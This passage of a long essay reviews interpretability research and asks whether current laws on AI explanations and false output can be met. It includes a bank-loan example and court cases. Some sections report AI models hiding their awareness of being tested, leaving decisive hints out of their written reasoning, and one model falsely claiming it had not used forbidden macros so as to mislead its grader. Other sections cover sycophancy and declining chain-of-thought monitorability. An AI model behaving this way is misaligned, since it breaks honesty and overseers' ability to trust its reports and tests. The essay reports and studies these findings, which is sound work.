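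Its main example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misbehaviour in safety tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0%, partly because it had become better at recognising tests. Researchers compared its activations on one pair of contrasting prompts to find a pattern associated with being tested, and subtracted that pattern while the model retook the tests. It then misbehaved about 8% of the time. The researchers understood very little of what the model was computing, and sparse autoencoders worked no better than the simple subtraction, but they had shown that the perfect safety score was wrong. The day after publishing the new plan, Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, said in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, that the work had influenced his thinking.

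Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for a podcast, writes that Nanda now considers the most ambitious vision for the field "probably dead" and sees no way to understand deeply and reliably what AI models are thinking. The DeepMind document is more cautious and says ambitious projects might still work with more time and money.

Anthropic, the company most closely associated with the ambitious programme, announced a similar change a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says the team used to focus on fully understanding neural networks by breaking them into parts. It now gives more weight to research that will help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside basic research that describes models at other levels of detail.

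DeepMind's team changed course partly because it was disappointed with its methods, whereas Lindsey mostly stresses that the need for usable tools has become more urgent. AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know why. Models also put less of their reasoning into words than they used to, so investigators catch less by reading what they write. And Anthropic wants to predict how training will affect a model's behaviour.

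### Are single neurons readable after all?

In the weeks before Anthropic's announcement, several researchers argued that the field had abandoned neurons too soon. If neurons are readable, researchers can study the model directly, without a sparse autoencoder, which leaves part of it out. In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already shown in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons can describe a model's activity as compactly as the features from a sparse autoencoder. They also traced circuits through neurons alone.

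Nick Cammarata makes the boldest version of the argument in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and helped to popularise the older view, whose most famous example was a neuron in an image model that responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. He now thinks that most neurons which seem to have unrelated jobs started with one job and branched out from it. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

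In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI could interpret about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure. He now estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese model, roughly 90% of neurons have one main function (counting each neuron's positive and negative activity separately) and only 2% to 4% remain unexplained. These figures come from different models, tools and definitions, so they don't show a fiftyfold improvement. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and the audits preliminary.

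In a follow-up study from the same company, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on another Qwen model. They switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations each time the model ran, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%, so its predictions depended mostly on a small number of strongly active neurons. AI agents then wrote a short description of what each neuron does. Using only that description, another model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

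That comparison is rather easy. A description such as "responds to Colorado" would do well simply because random passages seldom mention Colorado. Telling Colorado from Wyoming would be a better test of understanding. A harder test in the same study used the descriptions to simulate each neuron's strong activity word by word. When the researchers switched a neuron off and substituted the simulation, the model recovered 73% of the performance that a perfect simulation of that activity would have restored.

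Shone and Dunlap (2026), who worked with Anthropic, explain part of the earlier confusion in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. One neuron in a Llama model makes the word "John" more likely in response to both a question about a password-cracking program and one about the Gospels, because the program is called John the Ripper and John is the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron appears to do two unrelated jobs if we look only at the questions that activate it. When Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons contribute to the output, they found that a single neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

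Explaining a model's answer takes more than reading its individual neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a single fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, so a full explanation must also describe how they combine. Their practical results, in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), are useful but modest. Individual neurons detect harmful text better than a keyword search does, but usually less well than a classifier trained on labelled examples. Studying neurons also helped them show that most of the techniques they tested for removing dangerous knowledge from a model appear to hide it instead. This could matter to a regulator, because a company might sincerely report that it had removed knowledge that was still there.

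### Retreat or maturity?

Some researchers see the change of direction as giving up. In the comments on *A pragmatic vision for interpretability*, one reader objected that people who insist on results within ten years rarely make important discoveries, and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world. The reader thought much of AI safety research had settled for small improvements and stopped trying to solve the underlying problem. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from such improvements, which can greatly reduce the risk.

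The history of interpretability provides evidence for both camps. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, a defence of the field from Stanford, points out that research into networks' inner workings has led to better image classifiers and better language model designs, which nobody could have fully planned. But DeepMind spent months improving reconstruction scores, which is a good example of curiosity without a test. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, a reply to both camps, argues that each is right about something important but misses something else.

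The change looks more like maturity as a way of doing research. DeepMind's team compared a fashionable method with simpler ones, published the disappointing results and moved its effort elsewhere, as a healthy field should. But the change is a retreat for anyone hoping for a complete explanation of a large model. The neuron research might reverse it, and if Cammarata is right, researchers dropped the ambitious goal just as it was becoming easier. But his hypothesis is too new to plan around. People who want lawmakers to wait for a full explanation now have to say why they expect one, when two of the best-known teams that were working on it have turned mainly to other things.

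### Can written reasoning serve as the explanation?

If a model's chain of thought were complete and accurate, most of this work would be unnecessary. In the 2025 experiment that Barez and colleagues describe, Anthropic tested this and found that two models' chains of thought usually omitted a hint that had changed the answer. In another part of the study, the researchers trained models in artificial settings that rewarded following a hint to a wrong answer. The models learned to follow the hint in over 99% of cases, but in most of the settings it appeared in their chains of thought less than 2% of the time. The chains of thought instead contained arguments for the wrong answer. Explanations that left out the hint also tended to be longer than those that included it.

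Newer models also leave things out of what they write. In training, Claude Mythos Preview was given a task and told not to use macros, a kind of programming shortcut. It used one anyway and added a line to its program stating that it had not. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a natural language autoencoder to describe the model's activations in words. The descriptions referred to misleading whatever was grading the work, though nothing the model wrote mentioned this.

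Safety tests provide broader evidence. In one test of whether Claude Opus 4.6 would do something destructive while programming, the descriptions suggested that the model recognised it was being tested in 16% of cases, though it never wrote this down. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming benchmark, and less than 1% in ordinary conversations that users had agreed to share. These percentages are rough, because the researchers counted a conversation if any of 50 random points in the model's response suggested awareness, and checking more points would have given higher figures. However, the measure stayed level or fell when they rewrote tests to be more realistic. It also rose and fell as expected when they altered the model's activations to make it more or less inclined to suspect a test.

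A model's written reasoning sometimes reveals what the newer tool, the autoencoder, misses. In a test of whether Opus 4.6 would blackmail an engineer, the model's suspicion that it was being tested appeared more often in its writing than in the autoencoder's output. The 50 points examined covered only a small part of responses thousands of tokens long, and even points next to the written remark often showed no suspicion. A company that ignored the chain of thought because it is incomplete would have missed these cases.

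Written reasoning is likely to become less useful as models improve. A model that has to write down intermediate results to solve a problem leaves a record of how it got there, but one that can solve it without writing may leave none. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) that the ability to reason without writing closely tracks improvements in pretraining. If that continues, making models better will also make their written reasoning less informative, and developers won't be able to prevent this just by being more careful in the final stages of training. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The UK AI Security Institute, a government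 body that tests advanced models, also reported in December 2026 that written reasoning is becoming less informative.

A bank that used a language model to assess loans could still check the reasons the model gives. As with the £45,000 explanation, it can change the factor the model cites and rerun the application many times, because the answers vary. If the model still refuses the applicant just as often, the stated reason was wrong or incomplete. The bank can also change something the reasoning never mentions, such as the applicant's postcode, and see whether the decision changes. These checks don't require access to the model's activations, but they can only test factors somebody has thought of. Finding the others is one reason researchers still need to look inside the model.

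## What do existing laws require, and can today's systems comply?

Companies can already comply with most existing laws on automated decisions and false statements, though some will have to replace an opaque model with a simpler one. The main laws require companies to give people reasons they can use, take reasonable care and correct known errors. They don't require companies to explain a model's computation completely or to build a model that is never wrong. The European rule that personal data must be accurate is the hardest to satisfy, because developers can't reliably correct what a language model has learned about a particular person.

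### Europe's right to an explanation

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and seriously affect somebody, such as refusing a loan. Where the law allows such a decision, the person affected can generally demand human review, give their own view and contest the result. They can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

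Lawyers disagreed for years about how much information this meant. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) points out that the regulation mentions an explanation of the decision only in its preamble. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) interpreted the duty as covering how a system works in general, not why it decided one person's case the way it did. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) stressed that the GDPR creates no general right to an explanation, because the relevant articles cover only automated decisions with serious effects.

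The EU's highest court largely settled the argument in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-rating company, found her not creditworthy. When CK asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet said it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". It also sent her a score that showed very good credit, apparently the opposite of what it had told the operator. It argued that trade secrets excused it from saying more.

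An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this was not enough, but Vienna's city authorities declined to enforce the ruling. CK went to court again, and a court-appointed expert drew up a long list of what the company should disclose, including the mathematical formula, the value CK received for each factor, and a year's worth of other scores so that she could check her own.

The Court of Justice set a less technical standard. It held that CK had "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the system worked and of its result. The company had to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, clearly enough for her to understand which of her data it had used. A formula or a description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The system's complexity did not excuse the company from this duty. If the company believed that an explanation would reveal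 trade secrets, it had to give the material to a regulator or court, which would decide how much CK could see. The case then returned to the court in Vienna, which had to apply the ruling.

A bank can meet this standard now. According to the court's summary, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), it could be appropriate to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. The £45,000 sentence does this, and a bank can write it without understanding the model's internals.

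The words "actually applied" mean that a post-hoc explanation citing a factor the model never used would not comply, even if the bank believed it. Different explanation methods can also give different reasons for the same refusal, so a bank that wanted to avoid complaints could choose the most convenient explanation. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* discusses this kind of conflict of interest.

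Suppose a bank uses a language model to make a lending decision. The bank runs the application 200 times at each of two incomes, changing only the income, and the model refuses it 190 times at £30,000 and 10 times at £45,000. The bank can then truthfully say that income made the difference. If refusals fall only to 120, income is one reason among several, and the bank has to look for the others.

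A bank also cannot avoid the duty by having an employee sign off whatever the computer recommends. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the same court held that a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*. The EU's consumer credit directive also requires lenders to explain automated credit assessments. Its wording resembles the GDPR's, so *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* treats the GDPR as an important guide to what these explanations must contain.

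### America's duty to give reasons for refusing credit

Since the 1970s, American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, entitle a refused applicant to the specific main reasons. The lender cannot simply say that she failed to meet its internal standards or reach the required score. Under the official commentary, quoted by the credit-reporting trade association CDIA, lenders must "disclose the actual reasons for denial", even if an applicant may not see how those reasons relate to her creditworthiness.

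The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau applied this to AI in two circulars. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) says that lenders must give specific reasons even when they use black-box models that make those reasons hard to identify. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) adds that a lender may not pick a reason from the bureau's sample checklist if it wasn't the real reason.

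The CFPB withdrew the 2022 circular on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents on its list of *Withdrawn Guidance*. This made the CFPB's position on AI less clear, but it did not remove the duty to give reasons. That duty comes from the Act and the regulation, which the circular only interpreted.

The bureau has since changed Regulation B, but its final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), which took effect on 21 July, covers three other subjects and leaves this duty unchanged. The law firm Cooley reports in *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* that the rule ends the "effects test", which let people challenge a policy that treated everyone alike on paper but hurt one group more. An applicant whom the bank marked down for her postcode will still be told the reason, but she may no longer be able to use this regulation to challenge the policy's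 effect on her community.

This duty is harder to satisfy than the European one when a lender uses a complex model. Even if a higher income would have changed the result, income may not have been the main reason for the refusal, because a change in several other factors might have done the same. A lender that can't work out which factors mattered most needs a different model.

### What the AI Act adds

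The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include systems that assess people's creditworthiness, so the bank's loan model would count. The EU has postponed many of these duties, but they show what lawmakers expect of the technology.

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires developers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output and use it properly. They must also supply instructions that describe the system's abilities and limits. Article 14 requires oversight by people who can understand those limits, interpret the output, overrule it and stop the system. It takes account of which interpretation tools are available, so it doesn't require tools that don't yet exist.

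Human oversight is more likely to fail for lack of time. A loan officer who reviews 200 refusals in a seven-hour day has about two minutes for each, which is enough to approve the computer's recommendation but hardly enough to question it. Better interpretability research would help only if it made each review quicker. A bank can solve this today by hiring more staff or sending fewer cases for review.

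Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of individual decisions. The wording quoted in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) requires "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article covers decisions taken "on the basis of" a high-risk system's output, so it can apply even when a person has the final say. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. A bank can explain a refusal in these terms without tracing the model's computation, but it still has to know what the main elements were.

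### Rudin's case for models that people can read

In the 2019 published version of her argument against explaining black boxes, Cynthia Rudin urged organisations to use readable models for high-stakes decisions from the start. She also noted that European law required an explanation without making clear whether it had to be faithful to the model. The ruling in CK's case has since made this clearer, but the question does not arise with a readable model.

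Rudin argues that, contrary to common belief, a readable model need not be less accurate, at least for data that come in a table with meaningful columns, such as income and missed payments. For data like these, many different models often predict about equally well. If there are enough of them, at least one is likely to be simple, although finding it can take skill and computing time.

A small points-based credit score shows what a bank would gain. Suppose it has four factors, a maximum of 100 points and a pass mark of 60. Debts above 40% of income earn no points, debts between 20% and 40% earn 20, and lower debts earn 30. The other factors work in a similar way. This is how the loan applicant does:

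| Factor | Maximum points | Her situation | Her points | Average among those who just passed | Her shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debts as a share of income | 30 | 45% | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Missed payments in the past two years | 30 | One | 15 | 20 | 5 |
| Time in current job | 20 | Four months | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Time with a bank account | 20 | Eight years | 20 | 12 | −8 |
| Total | 100 | | 40 | 62 | 22 |

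She scored 40 and needed 60. To choose the main reasons, the bank can compare her points for each factor with the average among applicants who only just passed, a method from the commentary on Regulation B. Her shortfall is by far the largest on debts, so they come first. Her missed payment and new job tie for second.

The bank can also tell her how to pass. She earns £30,000 and owes £13,500. If she pays off £1,500, her debts will fall to 40% of her income and earn 20 points, which brings her to 60. Otherwise, she will still pass within two years if she keeps her job and misses no more payments. By then the old missed payment will no longer count and she will have the full points for her job. Each change adds 15 points, bringing her to 70.

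Because the table is the whole model, the applicant can also check it. If the bank has recorded a debt she has already repaid, she can see the mistake and how many points she lost because of it. Rudin warned that complicated scores with many hand-entered inputs are prone to typing errors that nobody notices. The bank's staff or a regulator can also question the table itself, for instance by asking why one extra pound of debt should lose an applicant 20 points if it takes her over the 40% line.

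### What a readable model can't do

Even if Rudin is right, a readable model may be less accurate in some cases, and a small loss of accuracy can be expensive. If a bank makes 100,000 loans a year and 3.2% of borrowers default under the readable model instead of 3.0% under a complex one, it has 200 more defaults. At £5,000 each, these cost the bank £1 million a year. Customers can lose too, because a bank using a less accurate model may refuse more people who would have repaid.

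A bank can measure the loss in accuracy by testing both kinds of model on its past loans. Rudin suggested that organisations that introduce a black box should have to report how accurate a readable model would be at the same task. This seems reasonable. If the two are equally accurate, the bank has little excuse for the black box, and if the gap is large, applicants and regulators can at least see how much accuracy would be lost with a readable model.

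Language models have no interpretable substitute. A points table or a small readable model can't answer customers' questions in ordinary English or summarise a contract. For these tasks, the options are an opaque model, a person, or no service.

But the bank's explainability problem is partly the result of choosing the wrong system to decide who gets a loan. The bank could use a language model only to read an applicant's payslips and bank statements and fill in the four entries in the table, and leave the scoring to ordinary software. The language model might still misread a payslip, but the applicant could check all four entries in a minute.

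### Accuracy duties and invented facts about people

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and maintain it while they are in use. Developers must state the level in the instructions. The article sets no figure, so a developer can comply by testing the system properly, reporting the results and showing that they are good enough for the system's purpose. This requires no breakthrough, though regulators and courts have a lot of room to disagree about what "appropriate" means.

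The accuracy duty covers the bank's loan model but probably not its chatbot, which only answers general questions and plays no part in the lending decision. For such a chatbot, the Act mainly requires that customers know they are talking to a machine. The article that seems most relevant to the invented Rule 14 would therefore not cover it.

The GDPR covers some hallucinations that the AI Act does not. It requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase data that are wrong. In April 2024 noyb, an Austrian privacy group, complained to the country's data protection authority on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date, and that it could block answers about the person only by hiding other information about them as well.

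A second noyb complaint, filed in Norway in March 2025, concerned a much worse error. ChatGPT had told a Norwegian man that he had murdered two of his children and gone to prison for 21 years. The story was false, but it included his real home town and the correct number and sex of his children. By the time of the complaint, OpenAI had added web search to ChatGPT, and noyb found that it no longer repeated the story. noyb's lawyers objected that the false data might still be inside the model.

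Complaints give only one side's reading of the law, but these two expose a technical difficulty. In an ordinary database, a clerk can find a wrong birthday and replace it. A language model may have no stored birthday to replace, because it may only be guessing, as DeepSeek-V3 was with Kalai's. To correct the model, a developer must teach it the fact, give it a source to consult or make it decline to answer. The second and third options work today, at least most of the time. But with present methods, developers cannot change one fact inside the model and be confident that the old answer will never return. Compliance may therefore depend on whether regulators treat a blocked answer as a corrected one.

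### Air Canada and the bereavement fare

Courts don't need a law about AI to deal with false output. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia, applied the ordinary law on careless statements. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him that he could travel first and apply for the reduction within 90 days. Its answer linked to the airline's actual policy, which did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets, applied within the time limit and didn't get the reduction.

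Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot said. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the website and that Air Canada was responsible for everything on it. He also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the website against another.

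Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. He ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, of which C$650.88 was damages and the rest was interest and fees. Air Canada said it would comply.

The case is a less certain precedent than its fame suggests, because a small-claims tribunal doesn't bind other courts and Air Canada defended itself badly. It gave no evidence about how its chatbot worked, and it relied on contract terms without producing them. But the tribunal applied a familiar and achievable standard. It required reasonable care, not perfection, and Air Canada could have met it by making the chatbot repeat the policy page. Courts sanction lawyers who file invented citations on the same principle, that whoever uses a tool is responsible for the result.

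### Walters and the journalist who didn't believe ChatGPT

Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025) describes a suit by Mark Walters, an American radio host and gun-rights campaigner, as apparently the first defamation case over a chatbot's output. A journalist, Frederick Riehl, had asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation. ChatGPT wrote that the lawsuit accused Walters of embezzling from the foundation. Walters was not a party to that lawsuit, and nobody in it had accused him of anything.

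OpenAI failed to get the suit dismissed at the outset but won it in May 2025, before trial. According to *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on the law professor Eric Goldman's blog, the Georgia court gave three independent reasons. First, a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact, because Riehl knew that ChatGPT sometimes made things up, had seen repeated warnings about this, and established within 90 minutes that the accusation was false. Second, Walters could not show that OpenAI was at fault. Third, he admitted that he had suffered no actual damage.

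Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a product it knew would hallucinate. The court replied that this standard would make OpenAI liable for every error, however careful it had been, and that no developer could then operate a model like ChatGPT. Walters needed evidence of what a reasonable company would have done and how OpenAI fell short, but he offered none. OpenAI's expert called its efforts to reduce errors "industry-leading", and Walters did not dispute this.

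Eric Goldman's blog finds the case too weak to teach much but notes two worrying implications. If warnings are enough to defeat a claim, nearly every suit of this kind will fail. And if courts judge companies by industry standards, a company as large as OpenAI will in effect set its own standard. Nataly Tedone, a lawyer who reviewed the ruling a year later in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (2026), doubts that the ruling's first reason will last, because as people trust AI more, it will be harder to argue that a reasonable reader wouldn't believe it. She thinks a similar suit would also struggle in England, where a claimant must show serious harm to their reputation, but that a suit over a false statement that spread widely could end differently.

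### Google's AI Overviews in Munich

Munich Regional Court I (2026) heard a stronger case. Google shows AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, with its search results. In January 2026, its autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam" to searches for a Munich publisher. People who ran that search saw an overview that began by affirming that the business was known for dubious practices. The overview linked the publisher and a subsidiary to subscription traps run by unrelated companies. Its main cited source was a law firm's warning about someone else, which mentioned neither publisher.

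The publishers complained by email on 2 February. Google replied that it couldn't process complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form. A search on 10 February still brought up much the same claims. Two weeks later, Google asked for more information.

Google argued that it was only displaying what other websites said, so it should have the limited liability that German courts give to search engines. The court held that the overview was Google's own statement, because it made claims that appeared in none of the linked sources. An ordinary search engine can't investigate every page it lists, but Google could at least compare its own summary with the pages it was supposed to be based on. The judges added that people can use the internet perfectly well without AI Overviews.

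The court also rejected the defence that users could follow the links and check for themselves. Newspapers are liable for a false headline even if the full article corrects it, and the court applied the same reasoning to a summary that readers can understand on its own. If Google weren't liable, the publishers would have no effective remedy, because the websites cited in the summary had never made the accusations.

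On 28 May the court issued a preliminary injunction that bars Google from repeating most of the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. It refused two of the publishers' requests. One concerned an alleged link to a debt collection agency, which the court thought was not damaging enough to require Google to prove it true, and the other concerned a statement the overviews had not made. The court decided the case under German law on reputation. The GDPR did not apply because the publishers are companies, and under the AI Act they could only complain to a regulator.

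Google described the errors as "specific and narrow" and has said it will appeal, according to The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable*. It will probably cite a Berlin court that took a different view on 1 June in a trademark and unfair competition case. That court treated AI summaries as a form of search result, which users understand to come from other websites. The law firm Grünecker, in *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), finds the Berlin approach closer to how AI search works and warns that the Munich approach could make companies remove too much. The Berlin reasoning is less convincing when the summary contains an accusation that no other website made.

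Google can obey the Munich order with present technology, but not as easily as a newspaper can delete an article. Its overviews vary from one search to the next, and the court noted that the banned claims might return even though they had stopped appearing. Google could filter them out or show no overview for searches about these publishers. Either measure would handle known errors, but preventing all such errors in advance is harder. An analysis cited in The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) found that 91% of overviews were correct, and at Google's scale the other 9% amounts to millions of wrong answers an hour. Automatic checks against sources would catch many of them, but not all.

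The facts of the Munich and Georgia cases were very different, so the courts may disagree less than they seem to about whether a reader's ability to check excuses a false statement. ChatGPT had warned Riehl repeatedly, and he never believed the false statement. The Munich judges saw no hint in the overview that it might be wrong. The publishers in Munich also wanted only to stop the statements, whereas Walters wanted compensation for harm he admitted he had not suffered. A company that relies on warnings would be safer in Georgia than in Munich, especially if its customers, like Riehl, already distrusted its product.

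### Which duties need a breakthrough?

The table sorts the duties by what a company such as the bank would need in order to comply. The last two rows are not duties under any of these laws or rulings. They are there because people often have them in mind when they say regulation must wait for better technology.

| Duty | Can companies comply? | How |
|---|---|---|
| Explain an automated decision to the person affected (GDPR) | Met today | Say which data counted and what would have changed the result |
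| Give the specific, actual reasons for refusing credit (US) | Met by choosing another system, if the present one hides its reasons | Use a readable score |
| Let staff interpret, overrule and stop a high-risk system (AI Act) | Met today | Give trained staff clear instructions and enough time |
| Explain the AI's role and the main elements of a decision (AI Act) | Met today for a readable score; otherwise may need another system | Describe both in plain language |
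| Reach and declare an appropriate level of accuracy (AI Act) | Met today | Test the system and publish the results |
| Take reasonable care over a chatbot's statements (Moffatt) | Met today | Restrict it to checked company documents |
| Stop repeating a false claim after a complaint (Munich) | Met today, at some cost in usefulness | Filter the claim or block the topic |
| Correct false personal data (GDPR) | Met today if blocking or looking up the answer is enough; beyond present technology if the model itself must change | Depends on how regulators read the duty |
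| Give a full and faithful account of a language model's computation | Beyond present technology | No law above requires it |
| Answer every question without ever stating a falsehood | Beyond present technology | No law above requires it |

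## Do companies have enough reason to fix these problems without new rules?

AI companies have good reason to reduce hallucinations when the customers who pay for a model notice its mistakes. They have less reason when the mistakes harm somebody else, and even less reason to make models explainable, because few people can tell whether an explanation is true. Companies have greatly reduced hallucinations without any regulator ordering them to, but they did so while facing lawsuits and expecting new laws.

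### What paying customers notice

A bank whose chatbot misstates the lending policy gets complaints and may have to pay compensation, so it will prefer a more accurate model if the price is reasonable. Suppliers have responded. In mid-2025 Axios reported that Anthropic was publishing advice on how to limit hallucinations, such as allowing the model to say "I don't know". OpenAI's guide for developers discussed how much accuracy is "good enough" for a business to launch a product. Google DeepMind was working with two universities on a system that uses AI to fact-check AI answers.

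Few banks can measure a model's hallucination rate themselves, but public leaderboards provide much of this information. A buyer can see that Gemini 4 Carbon seldom guesses and that Claude Fable 5.2 knows more, and choose whichever suits its customers. If a supplier's model ranks near the bottom, its rivals' sales staff can point this out to buyers.

Lawsuits add some pressure, though the sums range from Air Canada's C$812 to the €250,000 that Google risks for each violation of the Munich order.

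Web search is probably the best example of an improvement that no one required. OpenAI presumably added it to ChatGPT to make the product more useful, and afterwards ChatGPT stopped producing the false claim that a Norwegian man had murdered his children. No law sets a maximum hallucination rate, so companies can't have reduced theirs merely to comply with one.

### How much credit do markets deserve?

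The threat of being sued exists only because the law makes companies responsible for what their products say, so it is evidence that existing law works, not that companies would behave well without any. New law was also expected for much of this period. The EU passed its AI Act in 2024, and a company that wanted to sell to European banks had to prepare for it.

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of how people in companies try to make AI safe, fair and explainable. It found that staff are more aware of the problems than they used to be, and that the work has become more professional and routine. But many staff still lack training or support from their employers, and the tools they receive often don't fit their product.

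Deng and colleagues also want policymakers to use the "signaling power of anticipated regulation", because companies build up their teams when they expect rules. Some effort that looks voluntary may therefore be preparation for the law. The review can't establish how much, since most of the studies are interviews, with 27 people on average, and interviews can't show what the same companies would do if no laws were pending.

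Market incentives probably explain most of the reduction in hallucination. Models have improved mainly because they contain more knowledge and can look things up, and both make them easier to sell. It is less clear that companies profit when a model declines to answer, since each "I don't know" makes a chatbot less appealing to customers, who may try a rival that guesses.

### What users reward

Users don't always prefer the more truthful answer. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025), a Stanford study later published in *Science*, compared how 11 leading models and people responded to requests for personal advice. The models endorsed users' actions about 49% more often than people did (50% in the preprint). If people sided with the user in 40 cases out of 100, the models would do so in about 60. The models endorsed users' actions even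 when users described manipulating or deceiving someone.

The preprint also reports two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a conflict from their own lives with a model. Participants rated the agreeable answers higher in quality, trusted the agreeable model more and were more willing to use it again. Cheng and colleagues conclude that these preferences create "perverse incentives" for developers to train models to agree.

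Agreeing too readily is a different fault from hallucination, since a model can flatter someone without stating anything false, but the two can overlap. For example, a customer who insists that his bank's debt cap is 50% of income may well give a higher rating to a chatbot that agrees than to one that correctly tells him the cap is 40%.

Something similar happened with a real product, GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. An opinion post, *OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems*, attributes the model's flattery to training on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI had to withdraw one update because it made the model so effusive. Public ridicule helped to correct the problem, but only because the flattery had become absurd, and milder flattery would probably have stayed.

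OpenAI has since found a better use for users' reactions. It has AI models search past conversations, where users allow it, for signs that the user's mood got worse. Conversations with these signs are roughly twice as likely to contain breaches of the company's own rules for its models. OpenAI uses displeasure to find possible problems and doesn't train models to avoid it, which should make them less likely to flatter users. However, this method is poor at catching convincing hallucinations, because a customer who believes the made-up Rule 14 may thank the chatbot and leave.

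Businesses are harder to win over with pleasing answers than individuals are, because they can test a model before they buy it. But a bank that judges its chatbot by customer satisfaction scores would reintroduce the bias toward pleasing answers.

### Costs that fall on other people

Suppose that a wrong answer from a bank's chatbot costs a customer £100 on average, even after any compensation. One customer in ten notices and complains, and each complaint costs the bank £200, so the average wrong answer costs the bank £20. A fix that cost £50 for each wrong answer it prevented would save customers twice that amount, but the bank would lose £30 each time. If half the customers noticed and complained, the average wrong answer would cost the bank £100, and it would buy the fix.

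Some of the people harmed aren't customers. The Munich publishers could not punish Google by cancelling a subscription, and the Norwegian man whom ChatGPT called a murderer could not have protected himself by choosing another chatbot. When a lawyer files invented citations, the court and the other side spend time discovering that the cases don't exist. The lawyer may have to pay a penalty, but the chatbot's developer usually doesn't.

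Competition alone can't correct the harm when an AI system makes false statements about someone who isn't a customer, because that person can't stop buying the product. Bad publicity helps when a case is shocking enough to reach the newspapers, but a false statement about a little-known plumber probably won't get there.

### Speed and care

Companies also have to divide money and staff between accuracy and speed. Tim Sanders, the G2 executive, told Axios that companies could show how confident a model is in each answer but have no real incentive to. "Accuracy costs money," he said. "Being helpful drives adoption." Companies that need investors' money have another reason to talk about what their next model will do instead of what the current one gets wrong.

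AI development has recently sped up. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, estimates that Anthropic is developing AI about twice as fast as last year (ABC News, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says*, 2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has meanwhile called for the industry to slow down. At OpenAI, the number of experiments per researcher reached a record in mid-August 2026, according to Fortune (2026).

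Faster development may help with hallucination, since newer models have generally contained more factual knowledge. But it makes models harder to explain, because researchers have less time to study each one before the next replaces it. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the thoughts of AI models will continue to get harder to monitor.

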